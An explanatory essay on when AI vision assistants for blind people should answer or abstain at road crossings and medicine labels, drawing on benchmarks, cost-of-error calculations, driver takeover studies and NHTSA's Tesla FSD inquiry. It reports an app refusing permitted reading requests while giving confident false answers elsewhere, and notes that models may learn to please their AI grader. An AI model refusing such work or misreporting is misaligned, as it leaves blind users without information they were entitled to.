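*EgoBlind* is a harder test because it uses videos that blind people filmed. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published results for PAVE, their method for training models to give blind users more useful answers. They rewrote many of *EgoBlind*'s reference answers, then tested models on 1,091 questions, including 245 about safety.

Before any extra training, twelve small open models answered between 17% and 47% of the safety questions correctly. A version of the best model more than three times its size scored 39%, so size alone did not help. The table shows the scores of the three models the researchers then trained, with a standard method and with PAVE.

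| Model | No extra training | Standard training | PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 46.5% | 69.4% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.9% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0% | 47.3% | 52.2% |

Most of the best model's improvement came from standard training on the rewritten answers. With the full PAVE method, it still answered 61 of the 245 safety questions incorrectly.

These figures do not show how many of the errors would endanger someone. If a user asks whether a path is clear, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" each count as one error. A model with 75% accuracy could therefore be more dangerous than one with 65% if it gave more wrong "yes" answers.

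In one published example, a user asks whether the way to an escalator is unobstructed while a person is standing directly ahead. Nearly all the models without PAVE training falsely reported a clear path. The PAVE model answered "No." and received full marks for usefulness. That answer stops the user but does not mention the person, so the user cannot tell whether to wait a moment or find another route. Li and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how common such errors are.

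The reference answers can be wrong as well. In one video, a blind person asks, "Is it clear to cross the street now?" The original reference answer in *EgoBlind* was "Yes", but the rewritten one is "No" because a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on the street to the right. A model that certified the crossing would be marked correct under the original answer and wrong under the rewritten one.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score each original answer out of 100 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to rewrite those below 85. Four people then checked the questions and answers against the videos. These steps probably removed many mistakes, but GPT-4o mini also provided the rewards during training and scored the models' final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly.

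The researchers also tested how much the models used the video. Partly trained versions answered 27% to 31% of all questions correctly with no video. With the full video, the best model's accuracy rose to 66%. Shuffling the frames lowered this by only 1.5 percentage points. The small drop is not surprising, because many questions do not depend on movement. But someone deciding whether to cross needs to know whether a car is approaching or moving away, and frames in the wrong order cannot reliably show that.

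All the models failed on one hazard obscured by severe motion blur and on an exit whose direction changed when the user turned. Li and colleagues attribute these failures, which better phrasing could not fix, to the underlying models. Both problems are likely when a person is walking with a camera.

### Right once and right every time

The strongest current models do much better than these small ones on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

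The average for the five best models fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text.

Consistency matters to blind users because they ask similar questions again and again, with the camera at a slightly different angle each time. Suppose that a model is right 97% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that it answers ten questions correctly is

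0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one user in four would receive at least one wrong answer. Real errors tend to cluster on particular scenes, which would protect some users and expose others repeatedly. Someone whose usual crossing happens to be one of the difficult scenes could get a wrong answer there every week.

Asking again is also a weaker check than it seems. Two different answers reveal that at least one is wrong, but the model may also make the same perceptual mistake twice and give matching answers. The exam's questions are not about road crossings, so its percentages don't predict how often an assistant would be wrong at the kerb. They do show that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

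### Scoring a crossing or reading the signal

Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the danger of crossing on a five-point scale and explain its reasoning, which is the opposite of banning a model from judging crossings.

There is a good case for having a model rate how safe it is to cross and explain its rating. A person at the kerb who is given only a list of facts must combine the signal, the traffic and the behaviour of other pedestrians to decide whether to go, while standing in a noisy street. A model can consider all of these together. A scale can also express more than "yes" or "no", and an explanation gives the user something to compare with what they hear.

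The evidence that the method worked was weak. Even the best set-up matched the human label on only about 25 of the 55 images, and choosing among the five ratings at random would match about 11. Newer models would probably do better, but the test would still have the same limits.

Matching a human label shows that the model agrees with a person who looked at the same image, but not whether a vehicle arrived three seconds later, which the pedestrian needs to know. Like PAVE's accuracy scores, a match rate doesn't show how many of the errors were false clears.

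A better test would keep filming after each rating for as long as the user needs to cross, then count how often a vehicle entered a crossing that the model had called safe. This would resemble the stopwatch exercise that mobility instructors use. It would need far more than 55 examples, because a model that made no mistakes at 55 dangerous moments could still call as many as about 5% of such moments safe, at the usual 95% confidence level.

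OKO, an app for blind pedestrians, reports only the state of the pedestrian signal, which is a much smaller claim than saying the crossing is safe. The camera can capture all the evidence for that claim, and a tester can check each reading by looking at the signal at the same moment. If the signal is out of view, there is a clear reason for the app to give no reading.

A signal-reading app can still cause harm if it misreads the light or picks up the signal for a different crossing. Like a talking signal, it does not detect turning cars, and users may hear "walk" as permission to go. But its accuracy on signals can be measured, and users can learn to combine its report with the sound of traffic.

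At a crossing with no signal, an app like OKO has nothing to report, so the pedestrian has to listen for traffic or find another way across.

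## When is abstaining better than answering?

A vision assistant's answer may be wrong because the assistant misread the picture or because the picture doesn't contain the answer. For example, an assistant might read 100 mg as 200 mg on a sharp photo of a label. If the dose is on the back of the bottle, no model can read it from a photo of the front.

In late 2024, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and collected two weeks of questions from each (*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, 2026). One participant asked whether there was any blue mould on some cheese. The app replied that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. A better model might have found the mould if it was in the photo, but if it was on the underside, the participant needed another photo.

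Better models misread images less often, but they cannot supply evidence that the camera never captured. Hwang and colleagues published two examples in which GPT-4V was given still pictures of a crossing, which did not show movement, and reported no approaching car. When they added arrows showing how things had moved between frames, the same model reported a vehicle heading for the crossing.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) turns this into a rule for testing models. A question is answerable if the evidence contains enough clear information to determine the answer, and unanswerable if that information is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope. The model should answer every answerable question and abstain on the rest.

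Abstaining only when the photo doesn't contain the answer works for a test in which researchers have already sorted the questions. In real use, the assistant has to sort them itself and allow for its own mistakes. Suppose a person could easily read the dose on a medicine label, but the model misreads one dose in twenty. Abstaining would count as over-refusal because the photo shows the dose, but it might be the better choice for that model.

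Checking image quality is also not enough to establish that an action is safe. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes proposals for assistants to tell users when an image is too dark, blurred or ambiguous, and to hand over to a human when they can't handle a task. A bright, sharp photo of an empty stretch of road would trigger none of those warnings, even if a car were just outside the frame.

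### How much road an all-clear covers

Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 8.3 seconds to cross a 10-metre road. Suppose that another two seconds pass between the last frame the assistant used and the person's first step. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so in that time it covers

13.9 × (2 + 8.3) ≈ 143 metres

"It is clear" is therefore a claim about 143 metres of road, including any part behind a parked van, round a bend or outside the frame. For traffic in the nearer lane, the person only has to get past the middle of the road, so the distance drops to about 86 metres.

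Two seconds is optimistic for tools such as Be My AI, which wait for a question and then reply. *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take several seconds. With a five-second delay, the all-clear would have to cover about 185 metres. Ten of the study's 15 blind and low-vision interviewees stressed that delays could lead to failure or injury when their surroundings were changing. One said, "Even a little bit of delay can be fatal." A faster assistant would shorten the distance, but even with no delay the all-clear would have to cover 116 metres.

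The person's crossing time also varies. The woman in Troisi and Sauerburger's lesson took 10 seconds to cross the first time and 13 the second. A car at 50 km/h travels another 42 metres in those three extra seconds.

People also differ in how long they wait before stepping off the curb. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Time at the curb, not the rate of head scanning*, people with severe-to-profound visual impairment took 1.82 times as long to step off as people with normal sight. Most of their crossings started at about the usual time, but some started much later. The experiment had no traffic sounds and no assistant, so it did not measure how quickly people act on advice. But it suggests that a fixed two-second allowance would sometimes be too short.

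### Why "clear" needs more evidence than "car"

A vision assistant can warn the user after one good view of a car, but it needs evidence about every place a car could be before it can say the way is clear.

Suppose that a car is close enough to be dangerous at one in five of the moments when someone asks. The camera covers half of the places where that car could be. The model detects 90% of the dangerous cars in view, and on a clear road it wrongly reports a car 1% of the time. If it reports a car, the chance of danger is

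(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 92%

The model misses 10% of the cars in view and all of the cars out of view, which is 55% of them altogether. If it reports no car, the chance of danger is

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 12%

Even if a perfect model looked at the same half of the road, the chance of danger would still be 11% when it reported no car. Giving the original model a view of the whole road would cut the risk to about 2.5%, so here improving the view helps far more than improving the model.

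*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys. If 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, that is much better evidence that the city has none than if only 10% do.

### The cost of each reply

How sure an assistant should be before it answers depends on how bad each mistake would be. Chow worked this out for pattern-recognition systems in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers. If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the system should pick an answer only when the probability that the answer is correct is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it needs to be more than 80% sure.

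This version treats both errors as equally bad. At the kerb they are not, so they need separate costs. Let p be the chance of danger, F the cost of a false clear, A the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of abstaining. If correct answers cost nothing, the average costs are:

| Reply | Average cost |
|---|---|
| "It is safe" | pF |
| "It is unsafe" | (1 − p)A |
| "I cannot tell" | d |

Saying "safe" costs less than abstaining when pF < d. Saying "unsafe" costs less than abstaining when (1 − p)A < d. Rearranging these gives the rule:

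- Say "safe" only if p < d/F.
- Say "unsafe" only if p > 1 − d/A.
- Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose a false alarm is five times as bad as "I cannot tell", and a false clear is 10,000 times as bad as "I cannot tell". Then A = 5, F = 10,000 and d = 1, and the assistant should abstain whenever the chance of danger is between 0.0001 and 0.8. The next table applies these values to a nearly empty road and to the two results from the half-visible road.

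| Chance of danger | Cost of "safe" | Cost of "unsafe" | Cost of "I cannot tell" | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 | "Safe" |
| 0.12 | 1,200 | 4.4 | 1 | "I cannot tell" |
| 0.92 | 9,200 | 0.4 | 1 | "Unsafe" |

Nobody knows how much harm each reply does, but some conclusions hold for almost any plausible estimate. If an action has a 12% chance of being dangerous, "safe" is the best reply only if wrongly answering "safe" does less than about eight times as much harm as answering "I cannot tell".

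F is an average over all the outcomes of a false clear, including those where the driver brakes or the car misses. It also depends on the road. Troisi and Sauerburger cite US figures in which the chance of serious injury or death is about 20% when the vehicle is going slower than 32 km/h and 70% when it is going faster than 73 km/h. All else being equal, a false clear on the faster road does 3.5 times as much harm on average, so the threshold for saying "safe" should be 3.5 times lower.

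An assistant doesn't need to know p exactly, but it does need to know whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.0001, a true chance of one in 20,000 leads to the same decision as one in a million. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the system knows the probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises research by Fumera and colleagues, which found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

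Wrong estimates do the most damage when they lead the assistant to say "safe". If it estimates p at 0.00005 when the true value is 0.001, it says "safe" at an average loss of 10, when abstaining would have had a loss of 1. If it estimates p at 0.85 when the true value is 0.75, it says "unsafe" at an average loss of 1.25, barely worse than abstaining. Developers can train a model with rewards that reflect these losses, but training alone will not make the estimates accurate enough.

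### Proving one in 10,000

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of its assistant's all-clears are wrong. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent all-clears is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n all-clears without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.0001 takes about 30,000 all-clears without a failure. If one of the 30,000 is wrong, the limit rises to about 0.00016, and the developer needs about 47,000 all-clears in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.0001.

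Filming the road for 10.3 seconds after each of 30,000 all-clears would produce only 86 hours of video. Making the trials independent is harder. Thousands of all-clears from one street on one afternoon share light, traffic and blind spots, so they provide little evidence about other streets.

The developer also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful effects does not prove that a treatment is harmless, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. An app company that relied on complaints would miss many false clears, because a driver may brake quietly without the blind pedestrian ever knowing.

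The test must include traffic too, because on a lane where only one moment in 20,000 is dangerous, an app that always said "safe" would meet the limit without using the camera.

### An average does not vouch for one crossing

Even a well-tested rate of 0.0001 may not apply to the person who is asking. Suppose that 99% of an assistant's all-clears are for open roads, where it is never wrong. The other 1% are for sharp bends, where it is wrong once in every 100. The overall rate is

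0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Someone who lives by one of those bends and relies on the assistant twice a day would get a false clear about once every 50 days. More testing on the same mix of roads would measure the average more precisely but would not make the bend any safer.

Testing each type of crossing separately would help, but each type would need its own 30,000 all-clears. Conditions also change at a single crossing, as the Friday and Saturday results from the crossing outside Philadelphia showed, and no set of categories would account for a newly parked van.

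*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) raises the same problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method that some robots use to decide when to ask for help. The method's standard guarantees apply to the average over many cases, so they don't show that any particular answer is reliable.

The assistant at the kerb therefore needs current evidence about this road. Cameras facing both ways, a measured view of 143 metres and a recent estimate of the person's crossing time might together justify an all-clear, but a phone pointing in one direction provides very little of this evidence.

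### Coverage and selective risk

An assistant that never answers will never wrongly call an action safe, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how a more selective system can make fewer errors but answers fewer questions.

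Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions at the kerb, answers them all and gets 15 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 15%. After an update, it abstains on the 40 questions it is least sure about and gets 3 of the other 60 wrong. Its coverage falls to 60% and its selective risk to 5%.

Selective risk, like accuracy, weights every error equally. But with the costs used earlier, three false alarms total 15 and three false clears total 30,000, so developers should report false clears separately.

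Ortiz measured the trade-off with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model gave a confidence score with each answer, and the system withheld answers that scored below a chosen minimum.

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 98.7% | 23.6% | About 70 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% | About 18 |
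| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 1 |

Raising the minimum to 0.71 withheld 105 answers, about 52 of them wrong, or two abstentions for each error avoided. Raising it again to 0.92 withheld another 139 answers and avoided about 17 errors, or roughly eight abstentions per error. Eight abstentions would be well worth accepting to prevent a false clear, but too many to prevent a false alarm that is only as bad as five abstentions.

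Even at the strictest setting, one of 52 answers was wrong, which is far more than one error in 10,000, and the true error rate could be as high as about 9%. The questions were about events in videos rather than road safety, and newer models would probably do better. But a test of this size could not show that any model was good enough to certify a crossing.

Abstaining reduces selective risk only if the system withholds the answers it would have got wrong. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, participants asked 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photo. The app answered 468 of them (85% coverage), and 122 of those answers contained false information (26% selective risk).

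The app did worse on the 156 questions about text. It gave 118 answers, and 54 of them (46%) contained false information. It declined 28 questions, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive. The researchers counted these 28 replies as abstentions, but most were refusals, because a clearer photo would not have helped. The refusals withheld text the app could have read, and they didn't protect users from false answers about unreadable text, because the app gave confident-sounding answers to those questions instead of abstaining.

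### What "I cannot tell" costs the user

The case for abstaining is weaker if "I cannot tell" does more harm than the rule assumes. One harm is the loss of privacy. A blind person whose assistant will not read a letter about their salary may have to show it to a neighbour. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that such refusals create barriers to information that people may struggle to get privately any other way.

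The refusals were also unpredictable. The app transcribed a letter about one participant's salary in full but repeatedly refused to tell another participant about gender or eye colour. A user who can't predict when the assistant will help has to arrange other help in advance, which reduces the independence the assistant was meant to provide.

Someone at a kerb who hears "I cannot tell" may cross anyway, with less information than the assistant could have given. Crossing by ear alone is risky. In the roundabout study summarised in *Auditory distance perception in humans*, blind participants made riskier judgements than sighted people, even though they took longer and used fewer of the opportunities to cross. After each vehicle passed, they had to wait several seconds for its noise to fade before they could judge the next one.

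The rule can take this into account. Let w be the chance that the person crosses anyway after an abstention, and e the cost of the lost time or independence. The full cost of abstaining is then

d = e + wpF

and "safe" is better than "I cannot tell" only when

p < e / (F(1 − w))

The case for abstaining weakens as more people ignore the abstention and cross anyway. With e = 1 and F = 10,000, the threshold is 0.0001 if nobody does, 0.0002 if half do and 0.001 if 90% do.

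This calculation assumes that people cross as carefully after "I cannot tell" as after "It is safe". If an abstention makes them listen longer and that halves the danger, the threshold for the 90% case is only 0.00018. Even without this extra care, "safe" would be the better reply on the half-visible road, where the chance of danger is 12%, only if more than 99.9% of people crossed anyway after an abstention.

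If an assistant says "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, people are more likely to obey at first, but they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. On the half-visible road, if 90% of people ignore "I cannot tell" but everyone obeys "unsafe", saying "unsafe" initially cuts the average loss from about 1,081 to 4.4. However, 88 of every 100 warnings would be false alarms, and users who had learned to ignore them might also ignore a warning about a car that the assistant had actually seen.

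An assistant that abstains can still help the user by passing on what it does know. If it can see the walk sign but not the road to the left, telling the user both facts is more useful than saying only "I cannot tell", and it does not certify that crossing is safe.

### When there is another way across

The cost of abstaining also depends on what the person can do next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which this cost varies from case to case. The table below uses invented values of d, with F = 10,000 and A = 5 as before.

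| What the user can do next | d | Say "safe" only below | Say "unsafe" only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the phone and ask again | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Wait for a passer-by to help | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Walk several blocks to another crossing | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| Miss the last bus home | 5 or more | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

When another photo takes only a moment, the assistant can abstain often. It should still mention a car that is probably there, because the person may step off the curb before taking the next picture.

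In the last row, the penalty for abstaining is so high that abstaining is never the best reply. The assistant should then say "safe" only when p is below A/(A + F), or about 0.0005, and "unsafe" otherwise. The threshold cannot rise above that figure while F and A stay the same, however high the penalty for abstaining becomes. Raising the penalty therefore almost always changes abstentions to "unsafe" replies.

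A false alarm may also do more harm when there is no other way home. If A rises from 5 to 50, the limit for saying "safe" rises to about a 0.5% chance of danger, which is still far below the 12% chance on the half-visible road.

Sometimes the user has an alternative but doesn't think of it. The blind man who died at the crossing outside Philadelphia could have crossed a few blocks away, where the authorities had installed an accessible signal at his request. At the roundabout in the hearing study, people made safer judgements when they crossed farther from the junction, where it was quieter. If an assistant knows about places like these, it can suggest one, so that abstaining burdens the user less.

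### Questions a picture can settle

Answering makes sense when one view can contain all the evidence and the answer will still be true when the person acts on it. Reading a medicine label meets both conditions, because the words don't change and the user can turn the bottle until they are in view. The remaining risk is misreading, which better models and clearer photos can reduce.

The assistant should ask for another photo whenever a digit in a dose is unclear, since taking one requires little effort and taking the wrong dose can cause serious harm. Earlier research that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite found that two reading aids recognised every word on flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Newer models read much better, but GPT-4o still gave some participants the wrong dose.

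Answering "What does this label say?" takes much less evidence than answering "Can I take this?" The second answer depends on what else the person takes, when they had their last dose and what they are allergic to, and none of that is on the bottle.

An assistant can also report the state of a pedestrian signal if it does so quickly. According to *Individuals with severely impaired vision can learn useful orientation and mobility skills*, engineers time these signals so that someone who leaves the kerb within a set period after the walk sign comes on has enough time to cross. A prompt, correct reading is therefore useful, although it doesn't rule out a turning car. If the answer would arrive several seconds late, the assistant should abstain, because the sign may have changed by then.

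The case for abstaining is stronger in a corridor than when reading a label, but weaker than at a road crossing. If the camera shows the whole floor as far as a door five metres away, "I see nothing on the floor" covers almost everything the person will walk on in the next four seconds. A cane will usually find a box that the model missed, so that mistake is less dangerous than wrongly saying the road is clear. Missing a flight of stairs going down could be almost as dangerous, and from a distance the top step can look like more floor.

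## What has driver assistance shown about handing a decision back to a person?

When a vision assistant abstains, the decision goes back to the user. Partly self-driving cars have been handing decisions back to drivers for years, and researchers have timed drivers to see how well they cope.

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no help from a person within the conditions it was built for.

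A takeover request is a signal that tells the driver to resume control. The driver of a Level 3 car depends on it. A Level 2 car may also give warnings, but its driver is supposed to notice trouble without them.

The terms of many vision assistants make the user responsible for catching every mistake, like a Level 2 driver. But a blind person at a kerb usually can't check what the camera has missed. In practice, that person is closer to a Level 3 driver reading a newspaper, who needs the system to warn them.

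### How much notice drivers need

Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, had people use a tablet computer in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. The car then signalled them to take over, either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds' notice acted sooner but generally drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 metres in the extra two seconds.

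Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Their 26 drivers either monitored a simulated car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for monitoring and 6.1 seconds for reading, but individual times ranged from about two seconds to almost 26. A notice period set at the median would be too short for half the drivers. Some of the slowest may have seen no reason to hurry, so the longest times don't show how those drivers would respond to a hazard.

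In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when the request included sound or vibration instead of only a visual message. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate takeover times on the road, where a driver may not have had to take over for months.

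### Hands on the wheel

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation. A car can measure these actions, but it can't directly measure whether the driver has understood the situation, for example that a lorry is closing from behind and the next lane is free.

Understanding the traffic takes longer because a single glance isn't always enough. A driver has to watch another vehicle for a moment to judge its speed, for example. Someone who grabs the wheel and brakes after two seconds has a fast takeover time but may have braked in front of a lorry. This is why the drivers who reacted faster in Gold and colleagues' study were not safer.

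A user at the kerb faces the same gap between getting a decision back and being ready to make it. A user who hears "I cannot tell" has the decision back at once, but has no new evidence about the road. Getting that evidence by ear takes time, especially if the assistant's voice has been masking the traffic noise. An assistant that counted the user's "OK" as a successful handover would be making the same mistake as a car that treated hands on the wheel as proof that the driver was ready to drive.

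### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods. It has been in force since January 2021. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, and the United States is not among them.

According to an introduction to the regulation published on MarkLines, a car-industry information site, the system must handle every situation while it is active, including failures. The driver can override it at any time. When the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, the driver hears an alert and the car must suspend any built-in screen that the driver is using for something else, such as watching a film.

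If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. It normally starts this "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the request began, but may start earlier after a severe failure. The car slows down with its hazard lights on and should not normally brake harder than 4 metres per second squared.

Ten seconds is more than most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed, but less than the slowest took. If a driver takes longer, the regulation makes the car responsible for what happens next. It doesn't assume that a person who has heard an alert has taken control.

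The waiting period works only if the car can keep driving safely during it. The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on changing lanes and the minimum risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. A car that loses its view of the road without warning can't be relied on to drive safely that far, so it must detect problems before it loses that view.

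For this reason, the regulation also requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The car might slow down, hand over control or prevent the driver from switching the system on.

In June 2026, the UN adopted wider rules, with the new regulation numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the rules require manufacturers to manage safety over a system's whole life and to test it by credible methods. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

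### Tesla's blinded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Since Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, FSD has relied on cameras alone to detect the road and what is on it.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla chief executive Elon Musk as saying that the company dropped radar because vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and artificial neural networks were the way to a general solution. The article counters that a car could use technology that perceives the surroundings better than people do.

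Combining two sensors can add errors, because the software has to choose between them when they disagree, but a disagreement is also evidence that one of them has failed. A car with only cameras has to detect from the pictures alone that they are no longer good enough. Tesla built software that is meant to do this and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator calls it a degradation detection system.

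The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024. It followed four crashes in which a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on had entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The inquiry covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

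On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that inquiry and opened a deeper one, an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) extended the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then, NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The regulator also described the suspected defect differently over time. In 2024, it described a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. In 2026, it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Camera failure in fog may be unavoidable, but a car that keeps driving without warning the driver has a different fault, which better cameras might make rarer but not eliminate.

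In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same loss of vision thus kept the car from avoiding the vehicle and removed the clearest sign that something was wrong.

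Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla found in its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its closing summary of the first inquiry, NHTSA also noted Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that its direct photon counting technique eliminates the effect of glare.

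These figures don't measure how often the detector fails, because the inquiry started from crashes and doesn't count the times when FSD warned a driver early and nothing happened. Not all of the 3.2 million drivers necessarily use FSD, either. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the regulator believes that this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla had this problem even though it collects data from its cars. The maker of a phone app would find it much harder to produce a consistent count, because it may never learn what a user did after hearing an answer.

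### How late is too late?

An invented example shows what a few seconds' delay can do. A car is travelling at 110 km/h when glare blinds its cameras, eight seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. Let n be the delay before the alert and r the time the driver takes to respond. With speed v and braking deceleration a, the driver can stop in time if

n + r + v/(2a) < 8

The last term is the braking distance divided by the car's original speed. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it comes to about 2.2 seconds. A driver who responds in 2.5 seconds therefore needs the alert within 3.3 seconds of the glare.

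| Delay before alert | Driver's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s | Stops with 101 m to spare |
| 3 s | 2.5 s | Stops with 10 m to spare |
| 5 s | 2.5 s | Hits the vehicle at about 97 km/h |
| None | 6 s | Hits the vehicle at about 32 km/h |

In the third row the driver does nothing wrong. A log of that crash would show the alert and the driver's braking, so the handover might look successful despite the crash. In the last row the alert comes at once, but it still leaves too little time for a driver who needs six seconds to take over, which is about the median for the newspaper readers.

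If the car starts to slow gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as it detects the glare, it will be down to 67 km/h by the time the slower driver responds. It then stops with about 73 metres to spare. Slowing gently by default can therefore make up for a driver's slow response, but only if the car detects that it can't see properly.

### What the regulator asked

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. In one of them, NHTSA asks how long Tesla's driver-assistance system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how long it takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching off. Tesla must also list any conditions the system can't recognise at all.

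That last item would be worth asking the makers of vision assistants about. A detector trained on fog and glare may work well on both and still miss something else. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* cites condensation inside a camera's housing, which it says the system sometimes fails to detect. Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla on this subject, adds that the driver would have to look at the camera feed to notice the condensation.

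Another question in the letter is about Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned it from red to yellow and removed its chime. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that removing the chime would slow drivers' responses, since drivers react faster to requests with sound than to purely visual ones. A driver looking elsewhere could miss the silent alert altogether.

Tesla may have made the change to avoid false alerts. Suppose the cameras are dangerously degraded in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false alert in 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alerts would then be real. Drivers who heard a chime for each alert might soon ignore the chime. Tesla's actual figures and motives are not public, and NHTSA has asked for both, including any study of how the change affected drivers.

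A quieter alert is less annoying but doesn't improve the detector. Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alerts, but it also makes the detector miss more real cases or catch them later. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe this trade-off for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and to provide the counts of correct and incorrect detections.

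The regulator also asks for the emails, test records and meeting notes behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It describes the document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

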